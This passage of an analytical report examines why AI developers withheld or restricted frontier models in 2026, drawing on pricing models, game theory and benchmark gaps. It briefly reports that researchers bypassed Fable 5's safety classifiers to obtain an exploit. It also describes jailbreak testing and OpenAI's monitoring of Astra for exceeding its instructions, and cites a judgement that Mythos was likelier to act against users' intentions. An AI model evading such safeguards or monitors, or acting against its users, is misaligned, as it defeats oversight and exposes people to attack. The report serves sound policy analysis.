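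The public therefore got a model of this class two months after the announcement and three and a half months after Anthropic's own staff did. That second gap is shorter than the six months OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house, and near the bottom of the three to nine months that Kokotajlo guessed for a company with AGI.

Mythos Preview itself did not go on general sale in June. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as one of two forms of a newer model, the one with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and computer security. The other form, Mythos 5, has the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners.

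Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, about $2 million each on average. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. A token is a short piece of text, such as part of a word.

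By 7 April, many partners had used the model for several weeks, and Anthropic had also given a few customers access through a research programme. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that this early access may have counted as a public deployment. If so, Anthropic's safety policy required it to publish an assessment of the model's risks immediately. The policy also set a 30-day limit for publishing the assessment after some internal deployments. Counted from 24 February, that limit would have expired on 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic published the assessment.

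Anthropic has since made restricted access a permanent product. On 6 October, it expanded a programme for security professionals into three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Each tier includes the company's most capable models, with fewer of the usual blocks on security work.

### The danger Anthropic described

Anthropic withheld the model largely because it was skilled at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. The company reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

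Most of these findings come from the company that built the model, but outsiders have confirmed some of its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos Preview a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first to do so. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as with Claude Opus 4.6.

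The system card also reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, in a test run by an outside tester that Anthropic doesn't name. The attack would take an expert more than ten hours. This may be the institute's test under another description, so the result may not be separate confirmation.

In the same tester's trials, Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted programs. The simulated networks it did defeat had weak security and nobody defending them. The tester concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks of that kind without human help. That ability would be a serious danger if anyone could buy the model, but the tests don't show that well-defended organisations were at risk.

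Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview voluntarily, mainly because of the danger of hacking. Its safety policy did not require the restriction, as it explained in a footnote, and it did not think other dangers required it either. It judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

Anthropic also described the model as substantially better than its earlier models at software engineering, reasoning, office work and research. The public went without these improvements because Anthropic could not yet reliably block one other ability, hacking.

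### What the public could buy in the meantime

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the company's own chart showed Opus 4.7 beating Opus 4.6 and rivals' public models on several important tests but falling short of Mythos Preview.

Opus 4.7 was a small step up from Opus 4.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, scoring 156.2 compared with 155.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Anthropic was therefore selling a model about level with its rivals' while withholding a clearly better one. This is roughly what the theory predicts for a developer that is ahead, but holding a model back for safety would look the same.

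Anthropic also reported trying to make Opus 4.7 worse at hacking. It wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to lower the model's hacking ability without lowering its other abilities. A developer might attempt this by removing material about hacking from the training data or by giving the model less practice at it. In that statement, Anthropic didn't specify its method or report a measured reduction.

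Opus 4.7 is less skilled at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it is also less capable in general, so the difference doesn't show that the attempt to weaken its hacking ability worked. A comparison with Opus 4.6 would be more informative. If Opus 4.7 had improved at ordinary programming but not at hacking, the likely explanation would be deliberate weakening.

Anthropic also added safeguards to Opus 4.7 that detect and block dangerous requests. It had planned from the start to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model before using them on one as capable as Mythos. It released Fable 5 fifty-four days after Opus 4.7, so the order of releases matches the plan.

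### How quickly others caught up

Anthropic's advantage in the UK institute's test did not last long. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days after the Mythos announcement, also finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI could not have trained a model in response in 16 days, so it must have been developing GPT-5.5 already, and its staff may have had an equally capable model before Anthropic announced Mythos.

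Both models completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which shows that each can sometimes succeed but does not prove that they are equally good at hacking. With so few attempts, that score is consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The test covered one simulated network, and Mythos Preview may have kept an advantage in finding new vulnerabilities.

Open-weight models matter more in the long run because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch's index. If that gap holds, an open-weight model would match GPT-5.5 around late August. But the index measures general ability, and the gap in hacking could be larger or smaller.

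When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it wrote that capabilities like Mythos Preview's would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. Withholding the model could delay attackers by weeks or months, so the benefit depended on how much defenders could fix in that time.

### A head start for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt and colleagues, July 2026) estimates that value with a game among an AI laboratory, a defender who repairs software and an attacker who exploits it. The laboratory moves first and chooses one of three policies. Under a public release, the defender and the attacker get the new model at the same time. Under early access, the defender gets it immediately and the attacker gets it some weeks later. Under an embargo, neither gets it, and both keep using the previous model.

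The defender and the attacker then race over each vulnerability. The attacker must find the flaw and build an exploit, a working means of using it. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install. Each week, each player makes one attempt at one step, and better AI makes success more likely. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also study it to work out what it fixes.

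With Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues estimate, a player has a 31% chance each week of finding a given flaw, and the attacker then has a 26% chance each week of building an exploit. The average wait for a step is 1 divided by its weekly chance of success. The attacker therefore needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The defender has a 31% chance of writing the patch and a 37% chance of completing the tests, and shipping takes one week. That adds up to about 10.2 weeks. The same calculation with the estimates for Opus 4.6 gives the other times in this table:

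| Policy | Average time until the attacker has an exploit | Average time until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo: both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Public release: both use Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Early access: only the defender uses Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

On average, the patch comes out before the attack only when defenders get early access to the model. A public release speeds up both attackers and defenders, but attackers have fewer steps to complete, so they start doing damage before the patch is out. Attackers also finish first under an embargo, although both sides work more slowly.

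The payoffs measure this damage. The attacker gains 1 for each week it uses an exploit if nobody has installed a patch, and less as more users install one. The defender loses the same amount, plus a small amount for each step it takes. The laboratory's payoff is the defender's payoff minus 0.05 for each week the laboratory keeps the model from the attacker.

Better AI barely helps the defender if the attacker has it too. When both players move from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, the defender's expected loss falls only from 13.8 to 13.2, and attacks become more frequent. The loss falls to 9.5 if the defender uses Mythos Preview while the attacker still uses Opus 4.6.

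The laboratory does best by giving the defender a 24-week head start for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview if two vulnerabilities are contested, and 12 weeks if there is only one. Landolt and colleagues also tested four steps between successive models, drawing 150 random sets of success rates for each. Early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the step, and in 95% for the step to Mythos Preview.

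### What the game assumes

Early access wins 95% of the time when the success rates vary and everything else in the game stays fixed, so the 95% is not the probability that Anthropic made the right decision.

The cost of delay is the least certain part. Landolt and colleagues had no data on it, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which the laboratory faces a real choice. At 0.05 a week, a 24-week delay costs the laboratory 1.2, while the defender gains about 3.5 compared with a public release. Above roughly 0.145 a week, immediate release would be better than waiting 24 weeks, although a shorter wait might still be worthwhile. A laboratory that would lose most of its customers by waiting could easily have a cost higher than 0.05.

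The laboratory in the game also counts the defender's losses as its own. A real company bears only a small part of the damage that criminals do with its model, unless it expects lawsuits or new regulation. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory may therefore choose a shorter head start than would be best for society. But the game leaves out any benefit from using the model privately, and a company that gains from internal use may delay release for longer than defenders need.

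Landolt and colleagues got the success rates by having GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate them from test results. Five roles played by one model probably agree more than five real experts would, so the random draws may understate the uncertainty. The game also has at most three vulnerabilities, whereas Mythos Preview found thousands, and people can write and test only so many patches at once.

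Other simplifications in the game favour the defender. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, and the attacker cannot steal the model or bribe someone who has access. The game also has a single defender, whose access to the new model protects everyone. About 50 organisations actually had Mythos Preview, and a hospital running software that none of them maintained got no direct benefit.

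The most important factor this case leaves out is competition, because no second laboratory can give the attacker a similar model. Suppose GPT-5.5 gave attackers the same abilities as Mythos Preview after two weeks. By the game's estimates, the attacker would then need an average of about 7.7 weeks to build an exploit, while the defender would still need 10.2. Most of the benefit of early access would disappear, though OpenAI's safeguards could preserve some of it if attackers could not get around them.

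Anthropic's partners had more than two weeks, because many had started before the announcement. But Fable 5 was released nine weeks after the announcement, sooner than the 12 or 24 weeks recommended in the game. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to keep attackers from using its hacking skills after the release.

### Safety, computing power, publicity or advantage

Anthropic says it withheld Mythos Preview for safety, and some outsiders agree. Simon Willison published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) on the day of the announcement. Anthropic named a particular danger, published tests of it, gave vetted defenders early access and sold a similar model once it had safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had wanted to sell such a model as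 soon as it could.

Anthropic's heavy internal use of the model is consistent with this explanation, because the danger the company described was misuse by outsiders. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos Preview probably posed a greater risk of acting against its users' intentions than any earlier Claude model, because it was more capable and people supervised it less. The company still gave the model wider internal permissions than its predecessors had.

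Safety also doesn't explain why Anthropic became confident so quickly. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. It may have improved its safeguards that fast. But GPT-5.5 had also reduced the benefit of waiting, and a company under competitive pressure has a reason to decide that its safeguards are ready.

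Another plausible motive is a shortage of computing power, a common reason for withholding models in Field and colleagues' interviews. *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, bringing a Mythos-class model to general use*, a second-hand account on maxrave.dev, reports that Anthropic included Fable 5 in some subscriptions only until 22 June unless it had the capacity to continue. Fable 5 also cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview, which suggests that Anthropic could serve it more cheaply.

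This evidence is stronger for June than for April. If chips had been the only problem in April, Anthropic could have sold limited access to anyone willing to pay a high price. Instead, it chose customers by what they would do with the model and allowed only that use.

The Batch's *Behold Mythos!* reports that unnamed observers suspected Anthropic of seeking publicity, although The Batch itself considers the split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reasonable. Publicity explains the scale of the announcement better than the decision to withhold the model. Publicity alone can't explain how the model finished the UK institute's test or found 271 flaws for Mozilla to fix. Announcing a model too dangerous to sell does attract attention, but Anthropic could have got much of that attention by publishing the same results and selling the model.

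The view that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for competitive advantage follows from Stix and colleagues' general argument that a developer gains most by keeping its best model for its own research. Anthropic did use the model extensively in its research, and it kept the advances that improved the model secret. The restricted-access programme would also have suited a company that wanted to deter competitors by holding a model in reserve. But Anthropic gave access to Google, which makes competing models. A company worried mainly about copying would probably not have done that, even with a contract that restricted Google to security work.

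The research advantage also seems to have been modest. Anthropic estimated that the model less than doubled its overall rate of progress, even though its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. In a survey of 18 employees, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace a junior researcher. Several early claims that it had made a major discovery by itself turned out to be exaggerated.

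If Anthropic's estimate is right, using the model for 15 weeks before the public had anything similar gave the company less than 15 extra weeks of progress. The true gain is probably much smaller, because the estimate compares Mythos Preview with no AI at all, while Anthropic's rivals had strong models throughout those weeks and the public could buy GPT-5.5 for the last seven.

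## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, sold in restricted and fuller versions

In June 2026, Anthropic began selling two versions of the same model. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, but only a small group of vetted organisations could buy Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to approved users.

Both companies say they set the restrictions for safety. But firms in other industries have worsened products to charge different customers different prices, and a developer might also restrict a model to hinder its rivals. The terms of access offer some evidence about which motive the companies had.

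### What Fable 5 blocks

Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 in its classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests for four subjects, which are cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of the most advanced AI models. If a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Businesses that connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

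Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 outside those subjects. On cybersecurity, it performs like Opus 4.8. In the company's early data, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the switch. Anthropic has therefore restricted particular uses and left general ability almost intact.

Customers' experiences vary widely around that average. A web designer may never notice the classifiers, while a biologist will mostly get answers from Opus 4.8, because Anthropic diverts most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it accepted overly broad blocks to release the model sooner, and that it hoped to narrow them.

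The company was more worried about biology than it had been in April. It still rated the risk of catastrophe from new biological or chemical weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty. In one exercise, six teams used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three teams included plant disease specialists, and three had only general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all the specialist teams, which suggests that the model made up for missing expertise, though six teams are too few to be sure.

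The public version runs the full model behind safeguards, so its capabilities are restricted only as long as those safeguards hold. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

Anthropic lifts the restrictions by subject. Security organisations in Project Glasswing got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity blocks. The company planned a version for selected biologists that removed the biology and chemistry blocks but kept the cybersecurity ones.

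Anthropic has since relaxed one restriction. It says Fable 5.1, released in September, lets ordinary users search source code for vulnerabilities but otherwise blocks the same risky work as Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again describes one model with two sets of safeguards. Organisations doing security or biomedical work can now apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

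### What Astra's ordinary users get

OpenAI classed Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The company had already delayed the release by some weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

On 3 September, OpenAI gave Astra first to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for security defenders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get it within days. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that some users resented even that wait, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. By the following week, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* was advertising the model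 to businesses in general.

The restriction on hacking lasted longer. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explains that ordinary customers can use Astra to check that code is secure but not to create exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the testers and planned to extend access through a tier of the programme called Daybreak Blue.

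Daybreak applicants must be business customers or security practitioners. OpenAI limits their work to systems they own, run or have explicit permission to test. Another tier, Daybreak Red, offers models trained for security research. One of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, refuses fewer risky requests than the general model it came from, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

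OpenAI built much of the restriction into Astra itself by training it to refuse dangerous requests, and added classifiers as a second barrier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers may catch some of the remaining 8.5%.

Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, so two customers on the same plan can get different versions of Astra. OpenAI has not said in its announcements whether it tells customers that it considers them high-risk.

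Another safeguard affects people who have no interest in hacking. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and stops it if necessary. The company warned that this could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Astra nominally keeps its general ability, but a task left running overnight may stop before it is finished.

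Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. The restriction alone is weak evidence that Google is selling two versions, because a company that intends to sell everyone the same model may still start with a few customers.

### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using them. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*.

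The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it cut off everyone. Its customers would have found checking hard too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that such controls can apply to any company whose internal tools or AI agents send requests to the model, if foreign employees use those tools.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one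 of Anthropic's smallest.

If those tests are right, the Amazon researchers got only what attackers could already get elsewhere. But the tests come from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the flaw because its product was off the market. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless programming requests more often.

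The more dangerous version, Mythos 5, returned first, when the government approved some American organisations to use it again on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

Export controls caused this suspension, not any of the usual motives for holding back a model. An outsider who knew only that Fable 5 was withdrawn three days after launch might have guessed that Anthropic had run out of chips or discovered a danger. If a model had a typical seven-week lead on Epoch's index, an 18-day suspension would take up more than a third of it.

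### Why a firm might damage its own product

In *Damaged Goods* (1996), the economists Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee studied firms that make a finished product worse to sell it to a second group of customers. IBM, for example, sold a cheaper laser printer that was almost identical to its standard one but printed five pages a minute instead of ten, because IBM had programmed it to pause.

Suppose a developer has two potential buyers, and that serving them costs nothing. The table gives the most that each would pay.

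| Buyer | Full model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 50 |
| Second | 40 | 35 |

If the developer sells only the full model, it can charge 100 and sell to just the first buyer, or charge 40 and sell to both, earning 80. If it sells only the weak model, it earns at most 70. So with one version, it earns the most by selling the full model at 100, which leaves the second buyer with nothing.

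With two versions, the developer can sell the weak model to the second buyer for 35. It can no longer charge the first buyer 100 for the full model, because that buyer would come out 15 ahead by buying the weak model instead. The most it can charge for the full model is 85, which leaves the first buyer 15 ahead either way. The developer earns 85 + 35, or 120.

Nobody loses in this example. The developer earns 20 more, the first buyer pays 15 less, and the second buyer gets a model at a price it is willing to pay. The developer offers the weak version only so that it can charge the two buyers different prices. If both versions cost 35, each buyer would choose the full one.

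Now suppose a rival sells an equally good full model for 60. The first buyer will not pay more than that, so the developer has to match the price.

| Rival's price for the full model | Best income from one version | Income from two versions |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 100 | 120 |
| 60 | 80 | 95 |
| 45 | 80 | 80 |
| 42 | 80 | 77 |

When the rival charges 60, the developer still earns more by offering the damaged version alongside the full one. Once the rival's price falls below 45, it earns more by selling everyone the full model for 40. Competition therefore lowers the price of the full version first, and only stronger competition removes the damaged version.

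A developer that withholds its full model for safety reasons loses more money, and a larger share of its possible income, when it has a rival. With no rival, selling only the weak model earns 70, compared with 120 from selling both. With a rival at 60, the first buyer leaves and the developer earns only 35, a loss of 60 out of a possible 95.

A developer loses customers this way only if a rival sells what it won't. Anthropic and OpenAI both block advanced hacking, so neither can easily attract the other's customers who want it, but both could lose those customers to an open-weight model with similar abilities.

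### What the terms of access show

Anthropic's pricing is strong evidence against the damaged-goods explanation. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 launched at the same price, and both 5.2 versions cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If Anthropic were using the restrictions to charge different prices, Mythos 5 would cost more, since banks and drug companies would probably pay extra for the blocked abilities. Only vetted customers can get a version without the blocks, and they pay nothing extra for it.

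Anthropic does charge more for speed. Customers can pay double, without vetting, for a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly. Fast mode may cost more to run, so it isn't necessarily a case of damaged goods either, but it shows how the company sells an improvement when it has no reason to care who buys it.

The evidence on Astra supports the same conclusion, though it includes less about prices. OpenAI requires approval and an authorised purpose for advanced security work, and a more expensive ChatGPT subscription doesn't meet those requirements.

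The restrictions also didn't save either company money. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing cost of Astra's monitoring as significant. These expenses alone don't rule out price discrimination, since a firm that damages a product often pays to do so.

Vetting by purpose is what we would expect from a developer motivated by safety, and so is loosening one block in Fable 5.1 while keeping the others. But the restrictions also have a safety drawback. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix vulnerabilities.

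A company could still profit from vetting, because it gets to know large customers and government agencies, which may then buy its other products. That profit could be a side benefit of a safety policy or a reason to prefer vetting to other safeguards, and the access terms don't show which.

Google and other AI developers are still among Anthropic's security partners, which suggests that Anthropic isn't restricting hacking capabilities to protect a lead, since a company with that aim would shut out its rivals. OpenAI has refused to name Astra's first testers, so outsiders can't check whether they include rivals.

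However, two of Fable 5's four restrictions, those on distillation and AI development, target rivals. The limit on AI development also covers AI chip design, and Anthropic's terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic created vetting programmes for security and biology but announced none for AI developers.

Anthropic says the limit on AI development exists because other developers might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". If that were its only concern, it could offer full access to a rival that proved its safeguards were good. But Anthropic also worries about the overall pace of AI development, which even a careful rival would increase.

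Anthropic's own researchers, meanwhile, use the model without having to compete against it. The public model matches the internal one in most fields but gives less help with building AI, which is the kind of gap that would suggest a developer was keeping back an ability for its own advantage. The gap is narrow, since the classifier should not affect most AI research and Opus 4.8 will still answer. It also fits Anthropic's safety explanation. The motive for this restriction is the hardest to determine of any on the two models.

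### Complaints about hidden weakening

The original limit on AI development angered users because it was invisible, so they could not plan around it. Anthropic had disclosed the limit, but only in a 319-page system card.

Willison (2026) quotes the original wording, which named three possible methods. Anthropic could alter the user's instructions before the model read them. It could use steering vectors, which shift the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction as it answers. It could also add a small set of extra parameters trained to make the model less effective. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

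*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which Anthropic defended the secrecy on practical grounds. Users who can see when a safeguard triggers can keep rewording a request until it passes, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, and Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly. The company gave up the secrecy within days, so either the visible version was easier to build than it had expected or it decided that users' trust mattered more than the protection.

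A few customers could have received worse answers quite often without knowing why, even though the company estimated that the limit would affect only about 0.03% of traffic. It expected the effect to fall mainly on fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the limit would have affected at least 30% of what they sent. AI developers probably send more than the average customer, which would lower the percentage.

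Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that a developer can publish a careful account of how it trained a model to behave and then change that behaviour while the model is running. It says developers should therefore also guarantee what happens at that stage, and take the guarantee as seriously as their published rules for the model.

None of this shows that Anthropic secretly weakened Fable 5 in other fields. The company disclosed the limit, and in its tests Fable 5 and Mythos 5 performed about equally where the classifiers did not trigger. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but customers who suspect a general decline can run their own, using a fixed set of tasks with clear right answers. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70%, they would need about 300 tasks before the suspected change and another 300 after it.

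One afternoon of bad answers from a chatbot is poor evidence that its developer has weakened it, because the same model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. A general test would also miss a limit as narrow as Anthropic's first one. To find it, a tester would have to choose tasks in the restricted field and compare the results with those from an unrestricted copy.

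## How far ahead the unreleased models of late 2026 are

Most customers get restricted versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but vetted outsiders can use the fuller ones and compare the two. By November 2026, both companies also had stronger, unreleased models. OpenAI has published one measurement of its unreleased models. Otherwise, outsiders have to judge both companies' unreleased models by the mathematics they have produced and by what employees have told reporters.

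### What log-perplexity measures

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text and code. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, work through problems and use tools. Log-perplexity measures the result of pretraining as the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen, so a lower score is better.

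To calculate it, a tester takes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, converts it into an error by taking the natural logarithm and reversing the sign, and averages the errors. A probability of 80% becomes an error of 0.22, and 20% becomes 1.61. A model that made only those two predictions would score about 0.92, the same as a model that gave the right token a probability of 40% every time.

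*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November 2026, gives test scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Microsoft then reported a score for its MAI-2 on the same test. According to thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, put it "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra.

| Model after pretraining | Log-perplexity | Constant probability that gives the same score |
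|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2, roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.82 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began resolving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |

The percentages assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as developers usually do. A difference of a few percentage points per token grows over a longer passage, because the probabilities of the tokens are multiplied together. Over 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about 400 times as high as a model with a loss of 0.82 does.

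### The gap in OpenAI's figures

Pachocki's chart also includes newer models. According to thezvi, it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, then a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. As a rough estimate of the gap between internal and public models, the table puts the mathematics model about 0.06 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, or three-quarters of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

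The true gap is smaller than that estimate if OpenAI's newer public models have lower scores than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is no longer the best model it sells. The gap is larger if OpenAI has an internal model below 0.76. But Pachocki writes of the range from 0.68 to 0.7 as still to come, so the company's best model was probably above 0.7 in November, which would limit the gap to about 0.12.

The scores come from testing models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and thezvi notes that the company admits the sample is small. A model could get better at predicting that code without improving as much at law or medicine.

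A model can also lower its score without getting more answers right. Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two correct tokens, and another assigns them 95% and 30%. The second model has the lower score, 0.63 compared with 0.71, even though it is worse at the harder prediction. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a similar objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove accuracy.

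Comparisons with the oldest models may also be skewed, because GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4 and the chart may not correct for this. If the newer tokens contain more text, each one is harder to predict, and the newer models' scores look worse than they should. This could explain part of the apparent standstill between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, although thezvi doubts this.

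Some of the error will never go away, because no model can know what name a programmer will choose for a new variable. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the error is unavoidable. If the unavoidable error is 0.6, going from 0.82 to 0.76 removes more than a quarter of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.3, the same step removes only about 12%.

Log-perplexity's biggest omission is the effect of later training. GPT-5.2 scored nearly the same as GPT-4 but could do far more, largely because OpenAI had trained its newer models to reason step by step. Two models with equal log-perplexity can therefore be years apart in what they can do. A gap of 0.06 shows that OpenAI had a better starting point for its next product, but not how much more a customer could do with that product.

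### Mathematics from unreleased models

OpenAI had spent more than a year giving its models unsolved problems when the 0.76 model began to solve them. Pachocki describes a single Slack thread in which questions he and his colleagues had long thought about were answered one after another.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from an unreleased model, probably the same one or a closely related one. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

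Anthropic's best-known result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician on its staff, released the proof on 20 November. He had worked with an internal version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar but easier result. Part of that proof uses calculus in a way that fails for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this part with a series of transformations, and that Claude calculated how many were needed. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

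The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a person to read. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but it can't confirm that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. One day after the release, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, outside groups that develop Lean and formalise mathematics in it, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checking programs on a copy of the proof that could not interfere with the checks.

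That certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge says his method also proves a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving the original problem, has not decided whether to award him the prize. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the result but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

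The checks confirm the mathematics, but they don't measure the gap between internal and public models. An expert chose the approach, and a long project can use a lot of computing. A fair comparison would give Anthropic's best public model the same problem, the same mathematician and the same computing budget. Without that comparison, outsiders can't tell how much the better model contributed.

The gap may also be smaller in other fields than in mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* describes an argument by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can verify the answer. A model can practise on many proofs and get reliable feedback on each, but a business strategy is harder to mark. A lawyer or a marketing manager might notice little difference between Anthropic's public model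 and the one Alpöge used.

### The gap in months

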